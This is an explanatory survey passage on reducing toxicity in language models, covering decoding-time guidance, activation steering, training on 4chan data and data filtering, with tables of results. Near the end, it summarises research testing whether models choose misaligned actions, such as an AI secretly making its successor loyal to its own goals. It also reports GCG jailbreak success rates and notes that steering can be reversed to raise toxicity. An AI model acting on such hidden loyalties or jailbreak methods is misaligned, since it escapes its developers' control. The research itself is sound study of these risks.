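Reward-augmented decoding (RAD), which Deng and Raffel introduced in 2023, trains a model to predict how an unfinished sentence will turn out. DExperts and GeDi learn what toxic text looks like, but they don't learn directly to make that prediction. In *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) explain how RAD works and offer a more efficient version.

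To train its reward model, RAD cuts every labelled comment after its first word, its second word and so on, and gives each piece the toxicity label of the whole comment. Longer pieces count for more, so the weights in a four-word comment are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If three comments of equal length start with the same words and have toxicity labels of 0, 0.3 and 0.9, the reward model learns to predict their average, 0.4, for that opening. While the main model writes, RAD adds each likely next word to the text in turn, and the reward model predicts the toxicity. Lower predicted toxicity gives a higher reward, and RAD adds β times the reward to the word's logit.

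This requires a separate call to the reward model for each candidate. The cheaper version reads the text once, turns it into a vector *h*, and scores every candidate word *v* with

*h* · *w* + *h* · (*We*ᵥ).

The first term rates the text so far. The second estimates how much the word would change that rating, using the word's embedding *e*ᵥ. The vector *w* and the matrix *W* are learned.

The saving limits which rewards the formula can represent. The rewards can be written as a table with a row for every possible opening and a column for every next word. The formula can only produce low-rank tables, whose rows are mixtures of a limited number of patterns, at most one for each dimension of *h*. Troshin and colleagues give the example of a rule that blocks some full names and allows others, which could exceed this limit. Whether a surname is acceptable then depends on the first name before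 it, and a long enough list of names needs more patterns than the formula has.

The full version of RAD learned rewards that formed a low-rank table, although its training did not require this, which suggests that toxicity does not need a higher-rank one. When Troshin and colleagues trained the version that needs less compute to imitate the full one, it gave nearly the same toxicity at each level of fluency on GPT-2 Large and two Llama 2 models. Training it directly on the labelled comments made the text slightly less fluent.

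### SASA: measuring the distance from a toxic region

*Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, ICLR 2025) presents SASA (self-disciplined autoregressive sampling), which combines subspace methods with decoding-time guidance. Like ProFS, SASA looks for toxicity in the model's own representations, but it uses what it finds only to guide word choice, without deleting anything.

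The first step is to run about two million labelled comments through the model and record the representation of each comment's last token. Let μ₁ be the average for harmless comments, μ₂ the average for toxic ones, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how representations spread around their averages. SASA computes

*w* = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2 and *b* = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2.

The vector *w* sets the angle of a flat boundary through the midpoint *b*. If both groups form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape and are equally common, no classifier does better than this boundary. Ko and colleagues call its two sides the toxic and non-toxic subspaces, but each side is half of the whole space. SASA finds a single toxic direction, in the sense used for ProFS and GLOSS.

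The margin of a text with representation *g* is its signed distance from the boundary:

*m* = *w* · (*g* − *b*) / ‖*w*‖.

The margin is positive on the harmless side and negative on the toxic side. At each step, SASA computes the margin the text would have after each likely next word. A softmax turns these margins into scores *s* that add up to 1, and SASA adds β*s* to the logits.

Suppose the three words from the DExperts example have margins of 1, −2 and 0.5. The softmax turns these into 0.60, 0.03 and 0.37. With a β of 5, the logits rise from 1.0, 2.0 and 1.5 to about 4.0, 2.2 and 3.3, and the toxic word's probability falls from 51% to 9%. In one of Ko and colleagues' examples, which begins "I hate you" and ends "I wish you", the probability of "die" falls from 0.03 to 0.003.

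The formula has a mathematical justification. Suppose a developer wants probabilities *p* that favour high scores but stay close to the model's original probabilities *q*. One way to express this is to maximise

Σ *p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ − (1/β) Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ),

where the second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *p* has moved from *q*. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, makes *p*ᵢ proportional to *q*ᵢ*e*^(β*s*ᵢ). That is the same as adding β*s*ᵢ to the logit. The proof covers one word at a time and takes the scores as given. It doesn't show that the margin measures toxicity well, or that the best choice at each word leads to the best sentence.

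Ko and colleagues compared SASA with RAD, which uses the same formula but gets its scores from a separate reward model. The table gives expected maximum toxicity at each method's strongest setting (β = 500), with output perplexity in brackets. Both sets of prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model and prompts | Unmodified | RAD | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, harmless | 0.327 (6.6) | 0.114 (10.1) | 0.083 (12.1) |
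| GPT-2 Large, provocative | 0.883 (6.9) | 0.383 (10.3) | 0.267 (15.4) |
| Llama 2 7B, harmless | 0.323 (5.1) | 0.143 (6.4) | 0.101 (7.6) |
| Llama 2 7B, provocative | 0.870 (5.3) | 0.481 (7.3) | 0.426 (7.2) |

SASA reached lower toxicity than RAD in all four tests, but in three of them its text was less fluent. At similar fluency, RAD often did better. On GPT-2 Large with harmless prompts, RAD's toxicity was 0.114 at a perplexity of 10.1, while SASA's was 0.191 at 10.2. On Llama 2 with provocative prompts, SASA overtook RAD only at the strongest settings.

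SASA outperformed RAD more clearly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. At a perplexity of about 7.4, SASA's toxicity was 0.283 and RAD's was 0.408. Ko and colleagues suggest that this training makes a model's representations more informative about toxicity, which would help SASA because it relies on them.

How well these methods work also depends on the kind of toxicity. On Llama 2 with provocative prompts, SASA lowered Perspective's score for threats from 0.308 to 0.024, while RAD lowered it to 0.099. For profanity, the two methods were nearly equal, with SASA at 0.380 and RAD at 0.392. Even at SASA's strongest setting, the model still swore, continuing "I'm sick of all the politically correct" with "bullshit in the news lately". Adding a filter for 403 words cut overall toxicity from 0.426 to 0.178 but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7.

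Ko and colleagues also list figures for DExperts, GeDi and PPLM, but these figures make SASA look far more fluent than it is. The older methods' perplexities come from a different comparison, in which unmodified GPT-2 Large scored 25.5, while the same model scores 6.6 in Ko and colleagues' comparison.

### Adjusting the prompt's embeddings

RAD and SASA need labelled comments. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, February 2026) introduced TIDE (test-time iterative detoxification via embeddings), which needs none. TIDE changes the prompt's embeddings without altering the sampling procedure.

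TIDE first lets the model complete the prompt and scores the completion with a toxicity classifier. If *X* is the prompt's embeddings and Φ(*X*) the resulting score, the program adds small random changes μ*U* to the embeddings, generates a new completion for each change, and computes

*g* = average of [(Φ(*X* + μ*U*) − Φ(*X*)) / μ] × *U*.

This estimates the gradient without access to the inside of the model or the classifier. Suppose the score is 0.8, and one random change lowers it to 0.7 while another raises it to 0.9. The program moves the embeddings towards the first change and away from the second. Eight or sixteen random changes per step are enough. The program stops when the score drops below 0.5, after about three steps on average for GPT-2 Large. The altered embeddings still convert back into the words of the original prompt.

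Saglam and Kalogerias reran all the methods on the provocative prompts at a temperature of 0.1 and scored the completions with the same classifier. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a low value concentrates probability on the most likely word. The table shows the highest toxicity among three completions, averaged over prompts, with perplexity in brackets. RAD uses a β of 75.

| Model | Unmodified | RAD | TIDE |
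|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.591 (4.1) | 0.159 (6.3) | 0.156 (5.5) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.341 (4.3) | 0.146 (5.3) | 0.144 (4.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.572 (3.5) | 0.194 (5.2) | 0.184 (5.2) |

On GPT-2 and Qwen3, TIDE's text was as toxic as RAD's but more fluent, and on Llama the two methods were about level. TIDE had a larger advantage in the share of prompts with at least one completion that Perspective scored above 0.5 for toxicity. On GPT-2, that share was 0.3% for TIDE and 6.6% for RAD. But TIDE uses Perspective's scores while it runs and stops when the score falls below 0.5, so this measure tests exactly what TIDE optimises.

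Grading the same texts with Detoxify is a fairer test. At the closest available perplexity, TIDE scored 0.114 and RAD scored 0.121 on GPT-2. On Llama, TIDE scored 0.123 and RAD scored 0.127. TIDE kept a large lead only on Qwen3, where it scored 0.091 and RAD scored 0.237. TIDE will need another scorer anyway when Perspective closes, and it can use any classifier that returns a number.

In these tests, SASA barely lowered GPT-2's toxicity, from 0.591 to 0.579 at a β of 100. Saglam and Kalogerias explain that at low temperature one word has nearly all the probability, and SASA's adjustments are too small to change that. In the three-word example, a temperature of 0.1 raises the toxic word from 51% to 99% before any adjustment. Their explanation can't be complete, because RAD uses the same formula and lowered toxicity to 0.134 at the same β.

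At a temperature of 1, SASA lowered GPT-2's toxicity from 0.912 to 0.448, but RAD lowered it to 0.366 and TIDE to 0.324. In Ko and colleagues' test at the same β, SASA did better than RAD, scoring 0.433 against 0.596. SASA's advantage therefore seems to depend on the implementation and sampling settings as well as the model.

### Toxicity that no single word carries

A method that judges one word at a time can intervene too late. Once the model has written "Women are less clever than", almost any likely next word completes the insult. But after "Women are less", most continuations are harmless, such as "likely to smoke", so the method has little basis for intervening at that point.

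Defenders reply that their methods score each word in context. GeDi rates the whole text so far, and SASA's margin comes from a representation that includes the prompt. RAD is trained on unfinished sentences to predict how they will end. Liu and colleagues give the example "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Neither "her" nor "his" is a toxic word, but the anti-expert gives "her" a higher probability, so DExperts can steer away from an assault before the sentence describes one.

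These predictions help, but they are averages over possible continuations. If 5% of the comments with a certain opening turn out toxic, RAD learns to give that opening a toxicity of about 0.05, which is too low to steer the text elsewhere. The predicted toxicity becomes high only when a word that would make the text clearly toxic is among the candidates, and by then there may be no good alternative among the main model's other candidates.

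One experiment supports judging whole sequences. *UDDIA*, the method whose scores Pozzobon and colleagues recalculated, adjusts some of the model's parameters during generation. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022) reports that generating the entire sequence again reduced toxicity more than correcting the model at individual words. The researchers infer that toxic content may span many tokens. The two versions also used different stopping rules and adjusted different numbers of layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the whole text.

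TIDE scores complete continuations, yet it barely beat RAD on GPT-2 and Llama when Detoxify measured the toxicity. This could mean that word-by-word guidance misses little, but the test is poorly suited to finding what it misses because the continuations are only 20 tokens long. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* warns that this can be too little context to judge toxicity. Cutting a text off at a fixed length can also cause a false alarm, when the first letters of a harmless word spell a rude one. The DeepMind team found that automatic scores tended to agree better with human ratings when continuations were longer.

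## Keeping toxic data and steering the model afterwards

Developers can steer the output of whatever model they already have. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that removing too much toxic training data can make later control less effective. The researchers trained small models partly on abusive forum posts. These models wrote more toxic text than models trained on clean text, but wrote less of it than those models when both were steered away from toxicity. If this holds in general, filtering weakens the methods that developers rely on after training.

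Li and colleagues start from research which found that DPO and similar training bypass a model's mechanism for producing toxic text but leave it in place. They argue that if a developer can't remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, it may be better to sharpen that knowledge so the model can recognise and avoid toxic text. Longpre and colleagues had already found that filtering makes models worse at recognising toxicity. Li and colleagues add that few people now use a model straight after pretraining, so its toxicity at that stage matters less than its toxicity after further adjustment.

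### How activation steering works

The attention part of each layer has several heads that work in parallel, each of which outputs a vector. Activation steering can shift these vectors while the model writes. Li and colleagues use a version called inference-time intervention (ITI), which three of them helped develop in 2023 to make models more truthful. For toxicity, it has four steps.

1. Run toxic and harmless texts through the model and record each head's output at the last token.
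2. Train a linear probe on each head. A probe is a classifier that predicts from the head's output whether the text is toxic.
3. Select the heads with the most accurate probes and find a direction *v* in each that leads from toxic to harmless text. *CausalDetox* uses the average output for harmless text minus the average for toxic text.
4. While the model writes, replace each selected head's output *z* with *z* + ασ*v*.

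Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along *v*, and α is the strength the developer chooses. If *v* has length 1, the output moves by α standard deviations.

Suppose a head outputs (2, 1), *v* is (−0.6, 0.8) and σ is 0.5. With an α of 4, the shift is 2*v*, or (−1.2, 1.6), and the new output is (0.8, 2.6). With an α of 12, the new output is (−1.6, 5.8). Ordinary text would rarely produce an output so far from the usual range, and the later layers may not process it sensibly. This is one reason strong steering makes text less fluent.

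ProFS and GLOSS delete the toxic component of a vector, whereas ITI shifts every sentence by the same amount, including harmless ones. A developer can also reverse the direction to make the model more toxic. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which presents another steering method, warns that the features it uses to reduce toxicity could also be used to produce it.

### Entanglement

Steering along one feature's direction also changes any other feature whose direction overlaps with it. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement. For feature *i*, it is

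*E*ᵢ = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other features *j*,

where every *v* has length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. The formula uses the absolute value because steering also disturbs features that point the opposite way.

Suppose a model has to fit three features into two dimensions. If their lines are evenly spaced, they are 60° apart and each pair has an entanglement of cos 60°, or 0.5. Moving a representation 10 units along the toxic direction then moves it 5 units along each of the others. If the toxic direction were instead at 80° to the other two, its entanglement with each would fall to 0.17, and the same move would shift them by only 1.7 units. But those two would then be only 20° apart, with an entanglement of 0.94, so separating one feature from the others makes the others more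 entangled with each other.

When a model has more features than dimensions, some features must overlap. With *N* features in *M* dimensions, at least one feature must have an entanglement of √((*N* − *M*)/((*N* − 1)*M*)) or more.

Li and colleagues tested how entanglement depends on training data, using a tiny four-layer model with four-dimensional representations. The data came from three random generators, each with its own rule for producing sequences of the same four symbols. The researchers treated 12 distinct sequences as features, for which the formula gives a minimum entanglement of 0.43. They varied how rare one generator's sequences were and trained ten models at each level of rarity. The rare features were more entangled than the others. As their share of the data grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the average of the other features, about 0.8.

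By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text may store toxicity in directions that overlap with more common concepts, so steering strongly against toxicity would damage those concepts too. The toy experiment supports giving a rare feature an ordinary share of the data, but it doesn't show that a larger share would make the feature less entangled than average.

### Training on 4chan

To test the idea on a real language model, Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, an open design with one billion parameters, from scratch. They used C4 as the clean text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion, which they treated as almost completely toxic. They varied the 4chan share from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points and kept the amount of clean text fixed, so the corpus grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models for each mixture.

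The 4chan posts hardly affected general ability. The average score on eight standard tests was 0.51 or 0.52 for every mixture. On MMLU, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored between 31.2% and 32.8%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. But the models got steadily better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan posts in their training data increased.

The researchers then trained probes on 8,960 statements from ToxiGen. Average probe accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one. The gain is small, but the 4chan model also had more heads with very accurate probes. Those are the heads that matter for ITI, which changed only 30 of the model's 384 heads.

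They also found the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxic direction, and counted about 6 toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model. The clean model's list includes "Gay", and the 4chan model's includes "Jew" and "Jews", so both directions partly represent the targets of abuse. Steering away from such a direction could make a model less likely to mention these groups at all, but they did not test this.

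Li and colleagues also did not measure entanglement in Olmo. An accurate probe shows that toxic and harmless text differ along some direction, but that direction may overlap with other concepts. The explanation from the toy experiment is therefore plausible but unproven for real language models.

### Comparing models at the same loss

Li and colleagues steered the models at strengths of 4, 8 and 12, which they call weak, medium and strong. They also tried a written instruction to be respectful and avoid toxic content. The table gives Perspective's toxicity scores, multiplied by 100, for continuations of 3,000 prompts from each collection. The loss is measured on text from OpenWebText.

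| Training data | Control | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Instruction | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
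| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

At each steering strength, the 4chan model is less toxic than the clean one. But medium and strong steering damage the 4chan model more, so a fair comparison has to hold the loss constant.

At equal loss, the 4chan model has a small advantage over the clean model on RealToxicityPrompts, which shrinks from almost 4 points with weak steering to less than half a point with medium steering. With weak steering, the 4chan model scores 20.1 at a loss of 2.65. The clean model would score about 23.8 at that loss, estimated by drawing a straight line between its weak and medium settings. With medium steering, the 4chan model scores 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and a similar estimate for the clean model is 14.7.

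On ToxiGen, the advantage at equal loss is about 18 points with weak steering and 13 with medium. The 4chan posts came from the forum's "politically incorrect" board, which probably supplied many hostile statements about groups like those in ToxiGen, so the 4chan data seems to have helped most with the kind of toxicity it contained. The probes were also trained on ToxiGen, which may have contributed to the advantage.

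The lowest scores, 2.6 and 7.1, come with a large rise in loss, from 2.62 to 3.23, which is an 84% increase in perplexity. Li and colleagues did not steer the clean model hard enough to reach a similar loss, so it is unclear how toxic it would have been.

The written instruction gives a fairer comparison because it left both models with a loss of 2.62. It nearly halved the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts, from 46.1 to 24.8, but lowered the clean model's score by only 0.2 points. This fits the idea that a model must know what toxic content is before it can follow an instruction to avoid it.

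### More than 10%, and DPO

Toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan data rose to 10%, then increased again, although it stayed below that of the steered clean model. Li and colleagues do not explain the reversal. They expect the best share to differ between models and advise developers to find it by experiment. They chose the 10% model for their main comparison using the same tests on which they report its scores, which probably makes it look slightly better than it is.

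They also tried DPO on a general collection of preferred and rejected answers.

| Share of 4chan | ToxiGen after DPO | RealToxicityPrompts after DPO | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 33.9 | 19.9 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 26.9 | 13.2 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 29.3 | 16.0 | 2.75 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, the DPO results are much stronger evidence for keeping toxic data than the steering results. DPO barely changed the clean model's score of 31.2, but it lowered the 10% model's score from 46.1 to 13.0. The two models have nearly equal losses after DPO, so greater damage to the 10% model does not explain its lower score. The trend was much weaker after ordinary instruction fine-tuning, where the clean model scored 28.0 and the 10% model scored 25.8.

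A test with jailbreaks is less convincing. Li and colleagues used GCG, a program that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. With strong steering, GCG succeeded on 46% of 200 requests to the clean model and 38.5% of those to the 4chan model. The difference of 15 requests could be due to chance. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model more, and a model may fail to give a harmful answer just because it writes less coherently.

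### Would it work outside this experiment?

Li and colleagues' evidence does not support their claim to give a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data. They never trained a model on ordinary unfiltered web text. They tested the effect of adding posts from 4chan, an extreme source, to C4, which was already filtered. The toxic documents in web text are more varied than 4chan posts.

Using only one toxic source also makes the cause uncertain. Posts on 4chan differ from C4 in slang, format and subject as well as toxicity. A model might learn to recognise the forum's style, and steering could then work partly by moving the model away from it. The probe results suggest this is not the whole explanation, because ToxiGen's statements are machine-written and do not look like forum posts. Adding posts from a civil forum to the training data of a second set of models would have been a useful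 control.

The models are also very small by present standards. A larger model has more dimensions and is trained on far more text, so even a filtered corpus might contain enough toxic examples for it to learn a clear concept of toxicity. In that case, adding more would help little. But a larger model also has more features to represent, so the outcome is hard to predict without an experiment.

The most practical objection is that the 4chan model is more toxic when it isn't steered, and the developer of an open model cannot make users keep the steering on. Without steering, its toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts is about 50% higher than the clean model's.

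No direct replication seems to have appeared. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran the closest independent test in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained only on safe text. The others were also trained on material made from harmful web text, starting at the beginning of training or after 20% or 60% of it. This material included examples of refusals and rewritten passages that explain why something is dangerous.

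When the researchers had the pretrained models complete harmful prompts under ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The models that received the additional material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. Linear probes also separated safe from unsafe text more clearly when the material came earlier. These results support Li and colleagues' claim that ignorance of harmful content does not make a model safe. But they don't support keeping raw toxic text, because the harmful material came with explanations, refusals or warning labels. The test also measured harmful completions in general, not toxic language specifically.

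### Training on labelled toxic text

A developer can also keep toxic text but label it. Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed two ways to do this in 2023, and Li and colleagues included both in their comparison. MEDA adds Perspective's toxicity score to each piece of training text, for example "toxicity: 0.1". INST adds a sentence before the text saying whether it is toxic. To get non-toxic output, the user starts the prompt with "toxicity: 0" or "This is a non-toxic post".

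Labels help because a model trained without them has to infer from the context whether the text it is continuing is toxic. Suppose an insult has a probability of 0.3 in toxic text and 0.01 in harmless text. If the model infers from the prompt a 40% chance that the text is toxic, it gives the insult a probability of 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.126. If an abusive prompt raises that chance to 90%, the probability becomes 0.271. A model that has learned to use the labels would keep it at 0.01 in both cases when given the harmless label.

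In Li and colleagues' tests, MEDA scored 22.0 on ToxiGen and 28.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, with a loss of 2.71. INST scored 19.0 and 30.1, with a loss of 2.73. Compared with the clean model with medium steering, which had a similar loss, both did better on ToxiGen but much worse on RealToxicityPrompts. The 4chan model with weak steering beat MEDA and INST on both tests, with a lower loss. Li and colleagues suggest that artificial labels distort the language a model learns.

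The clean model's scores on RealToxicityPrompts were only slightly higher than those of MEDA and INST, so the labels evidently had little effect there, possibly because the prompt's own words outweighed the label. Sam and colleagues instead put their warning label inside the text of harmful documents, inserting a special marker with a 5% chance at each position, so the model learned to predict the marker when a passage was harmful. While the model writes, their program keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker. This worked best when the model had seen the markers from the beginning of training.

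In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to stop the prompt from overriding the control. Their model, Mancelle-3B, receives descriptions of the coming text through a separate component called an encoder. The part that writes the text can read from the encoder, but the text can't change what the encoder holds. During training, the researchers also spliced together segments of different documents. This made the earlier text a poor guide to what came next, so the model had to rely on the descriptions.

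Mancelle-3B has 844 controls, each for a group of related features of meaning. Castillo and colleagues found that they could steer it more strongly than they could steer comparable open models with prompts or activation steering, and that it withstood adversarial prompts that defeated those methods. The controls cover meaning in general and are not toxicity labels, so these results can't be compared directly with those for MEDA and INST. But they suggest that a label learned in pretraining can keep working under a hostile prompt if the model is built around it.

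Labelling may also help when a developer fine-tunes an existing model on toxic text. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 24,000 persuasive but toxic Reddit replies, with a prompt that requested a mean or harassing reply. Prompts like this limited later harassment more than unrelated ones such as "Answer in English" did. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to be abusive when asked, rather than in general.

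### Adding good examples

Developers can also add examples of good behaviour without removing the bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this on misalignment rather than toxicity. Misalignment is the tendency of an AI system to pursue aims that its developers did not intend. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters and gave them thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

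A model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out text about AI lowered this to 31%. Keeping that text and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the training data, lowered it to 9%. The researchers had written the documents to match the test scenarios, but on a second set of questions with no matching documents, adding them still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, while filtering alone lowered it to 22%.

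This comparison is somewhat unfair to filtering. The filter removed most discussion of AI, including examples of good behaviour, so the filtered model had few examples to learn from of how an AI should act. The added documents often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so the model learns about both options. After further training with DPO, a model trained on *extra* documents about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues connect this finding with Li and colleagues' result, although Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind.

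In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied refusals in one-billion-parameter models whose pretraining ended with 500 million tokens of different kinds of text. One model was trained on harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts, and another on ordinary web pages. After fine-tuning on instructions, the two refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO on general data then lowered the refusal rate by 24 percentage points in the model trained on critiques and by 32 in the other. The harmful text came with commentary, as in Sam and colleagues' experiment, so the benefit may come from the commentary and not from the harmful text.

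### Newer steering methods and their cost in fluency

Better steering methods could make the choice of training data less important. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, borrow a method from engineering called the linear quadratic regulator. Their version, A-LQR, sets a target for how far each layer's representation should lie along the harmless direction *v*. The shift it adds at each layer is

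(target − *v* · *z*)*Kv*,

where *z* is the current representation. The matrix *K* takes into account how later layers will transform the shift, so that small changes are enough to reach the targets. If the target is 3 and *v* · *z* is 1, the difference is 2. If *v* · *z* is already 3, A-LQR adds nothing, whereas ITI would add its usual amount.

Skifstad and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and counted the continuations that a toxicity classifier flagged. They used a separate model to measure the output's perplexity (shown in brackets).

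| Model | Unmodified | ITI | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16% (8.95) | 0.96% (10.24) | 0.18% (12.26) |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14% (6.74) | 0.64% (9.39) | 0.12% (8.35) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.26% (8.30) | 0.96% (8.79) | 0.12% (9.01) |

A-LQR left at most about two toxic continuations per thousand, and the models' MMLU scores hardly changed. Perplexity rose by 37% for Gemma, 24% for Llama and 9% for Qwen. For Qwen2.5 32B, A-LQR lowered the toxic share from 3.72% to 0.22% and raised perplexity by only 3%, so steering may reduce fluency less in larger models. On Gemma, a simpler method called Mean-AcT lowered the toxic share to 0.50% with no rise in perplexity. Most of the reduction on Gemma was therefore possible without losing fluency, and only the last third of a percentage point came with a large rise in perplexity.

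*CausalDetox* improves on ITI by choosing different heads. An accurate probe shows that a head's output is associated with toxicity, but not that the head causes toxic text. For each head, *CausalDetox* estimates the probability that the text would be toxic with the head's toxic signal and harmless without it, then selects the heads with the highest estimates. On sentences based on ToxiGen, ITI lowered Llama 3 8B's Detoxify score from 0.250 to 0.208 but raised perplexity from 13.0 to 19.4. With the causally selected heads, the score fell to 0.183 and perplexity stayed at 13.0.

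Human raters also found less toxicity after steering. They judged 60 texts from each version of Llama, and their average toxicity ratings were 0.240 without steering, 0.203 with ITI and 0.184 with *CausalDetox*. The difference between the two steering methods is tiny, equivalent to about one text in 60.

Stronger steering lowers toxicity but quickly makes the text worse. On ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences with polite rewrites, doubling the strength on 72 of Llama's heads lowered toxicity from 0.323 to 0.011. However, perplexity rose from 14.0 to 29.9, and an AI judge's fluency rating fell from 1.28 to 0.45. With 18 heads of Mistral 7B, increasing the strength from 2 to 5 cut toxicity from 0.289 to 0.046 but raised perplexity from 9.5 to 71.8. Steering had little effect on Qwen 7B, whose toxicity never fell below 0.38. The developer therefore has to find a suitable strength for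 each model.

Much of this damage is avoidable if the steering acts only where the text is toxic. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate to existing methods. At each layer, a small classifier estimates the probability *h* that a token's representation belongs to toxic text. The program then uses

(1 − *h*) × original representation + *h* × steered representation.

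A token with an *h* of 0.05 receives 5% of the usual shift, while one with an *h* of 0.9 receives 90%. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that the gate consistently improved the balance between reducing toxicity and preserving the model's ability. The gate depends on the model's representations separating toxic from harmless text, and Li and colleagues found that training on 4chan data improves this separation. A gate might therefore work better in a model trained on toxic text, but neither team tested the combination.

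## Filtering and output control tested on the same model

Researchers have mostly tested filtering, editing and steering in separate studies, each with its own model, prompts and classifier, so it is hard to tell which removes the most toxicity or does the most harm. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (DeepMind, 2021) makes the most direct comparison. It trained four models with the same 1.4-billion-parameter architecture, one on the C4 corpus and one on each of three filtered versions of it, then applied two kinds of output control to them. It also had people judge the output, and measured whether the methods harmed some groups more than others. The models are small by current standards, and none was trained as a chatbot.

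### How much toxicity each method removed

The three data filters discarded documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, leaving 85%, 57% and 22% of the corpus respectively. The output filter generated up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none passed. PPLM, the other form of output control, adjusts the model's activations at every word. The table gives the probability of toxicity.

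| Version of the model | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Data filter, 85% kept | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Data filter, 57% kept | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Data filter, 22% kept | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Output filter and PPLM | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Strictest data filter and PPLM | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
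| Strictest data filter and output filter | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The output filter did better than the strictest data filter, although the grading favoured the data filter because Perspective both filtered the training data and graded the results. The output filter used a classifier the team had trained separately. PPLM was the weakest method on toxic prompts. Adding it to the other two left the probability of toxicity on these prompts at 0.08, but slightly lowered expected maximum toxicity, from 0.28 to 0.25.

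Data filtering and output filtering combine well because they act at different stages. If a data filter lowers the rate of toxic continuations for a prompt from 60% to 30%, the chance that four samples are all toxic falls from 13% to less than 1%.

Whether data filtering or output filtering works better alone depends on the length of the text. When the DeepMind team allowed continuations of up to 100 tokens and cut off unfinished sentences, the strictest data filter scored 0.24 for toxicity on toxic prompts and the output filter scored 0.29. On harmless prompts, the output filter was still slightly better, at 0.02 compared with 0.04. Neither method is clearly better at reducing toxicity, so the choice depends largely on how much damage each one does.

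### Damage to the model

An output filter doesn't change the model's weights, so any lasting damage to the model in this experiment came from the data filters. The table shows the loss on C4 documents with low and high Perspective scores, and on Wikipedia articles. The last column shows accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word that depends on the whole passage before it. The bottom row is for a smaller model that the team trained on C4 without a toxicity filter.

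| Model | Loss, scores below 0.1 | Loss, scores of 0.5 or more | Loss, Wikipedia | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 | 50.1% |
| Data filter, 85% kept | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 48.5% |
| Data filter, 57% kept | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 | 43.9% |
| Data filter, 22% kept | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 | 34.9% |
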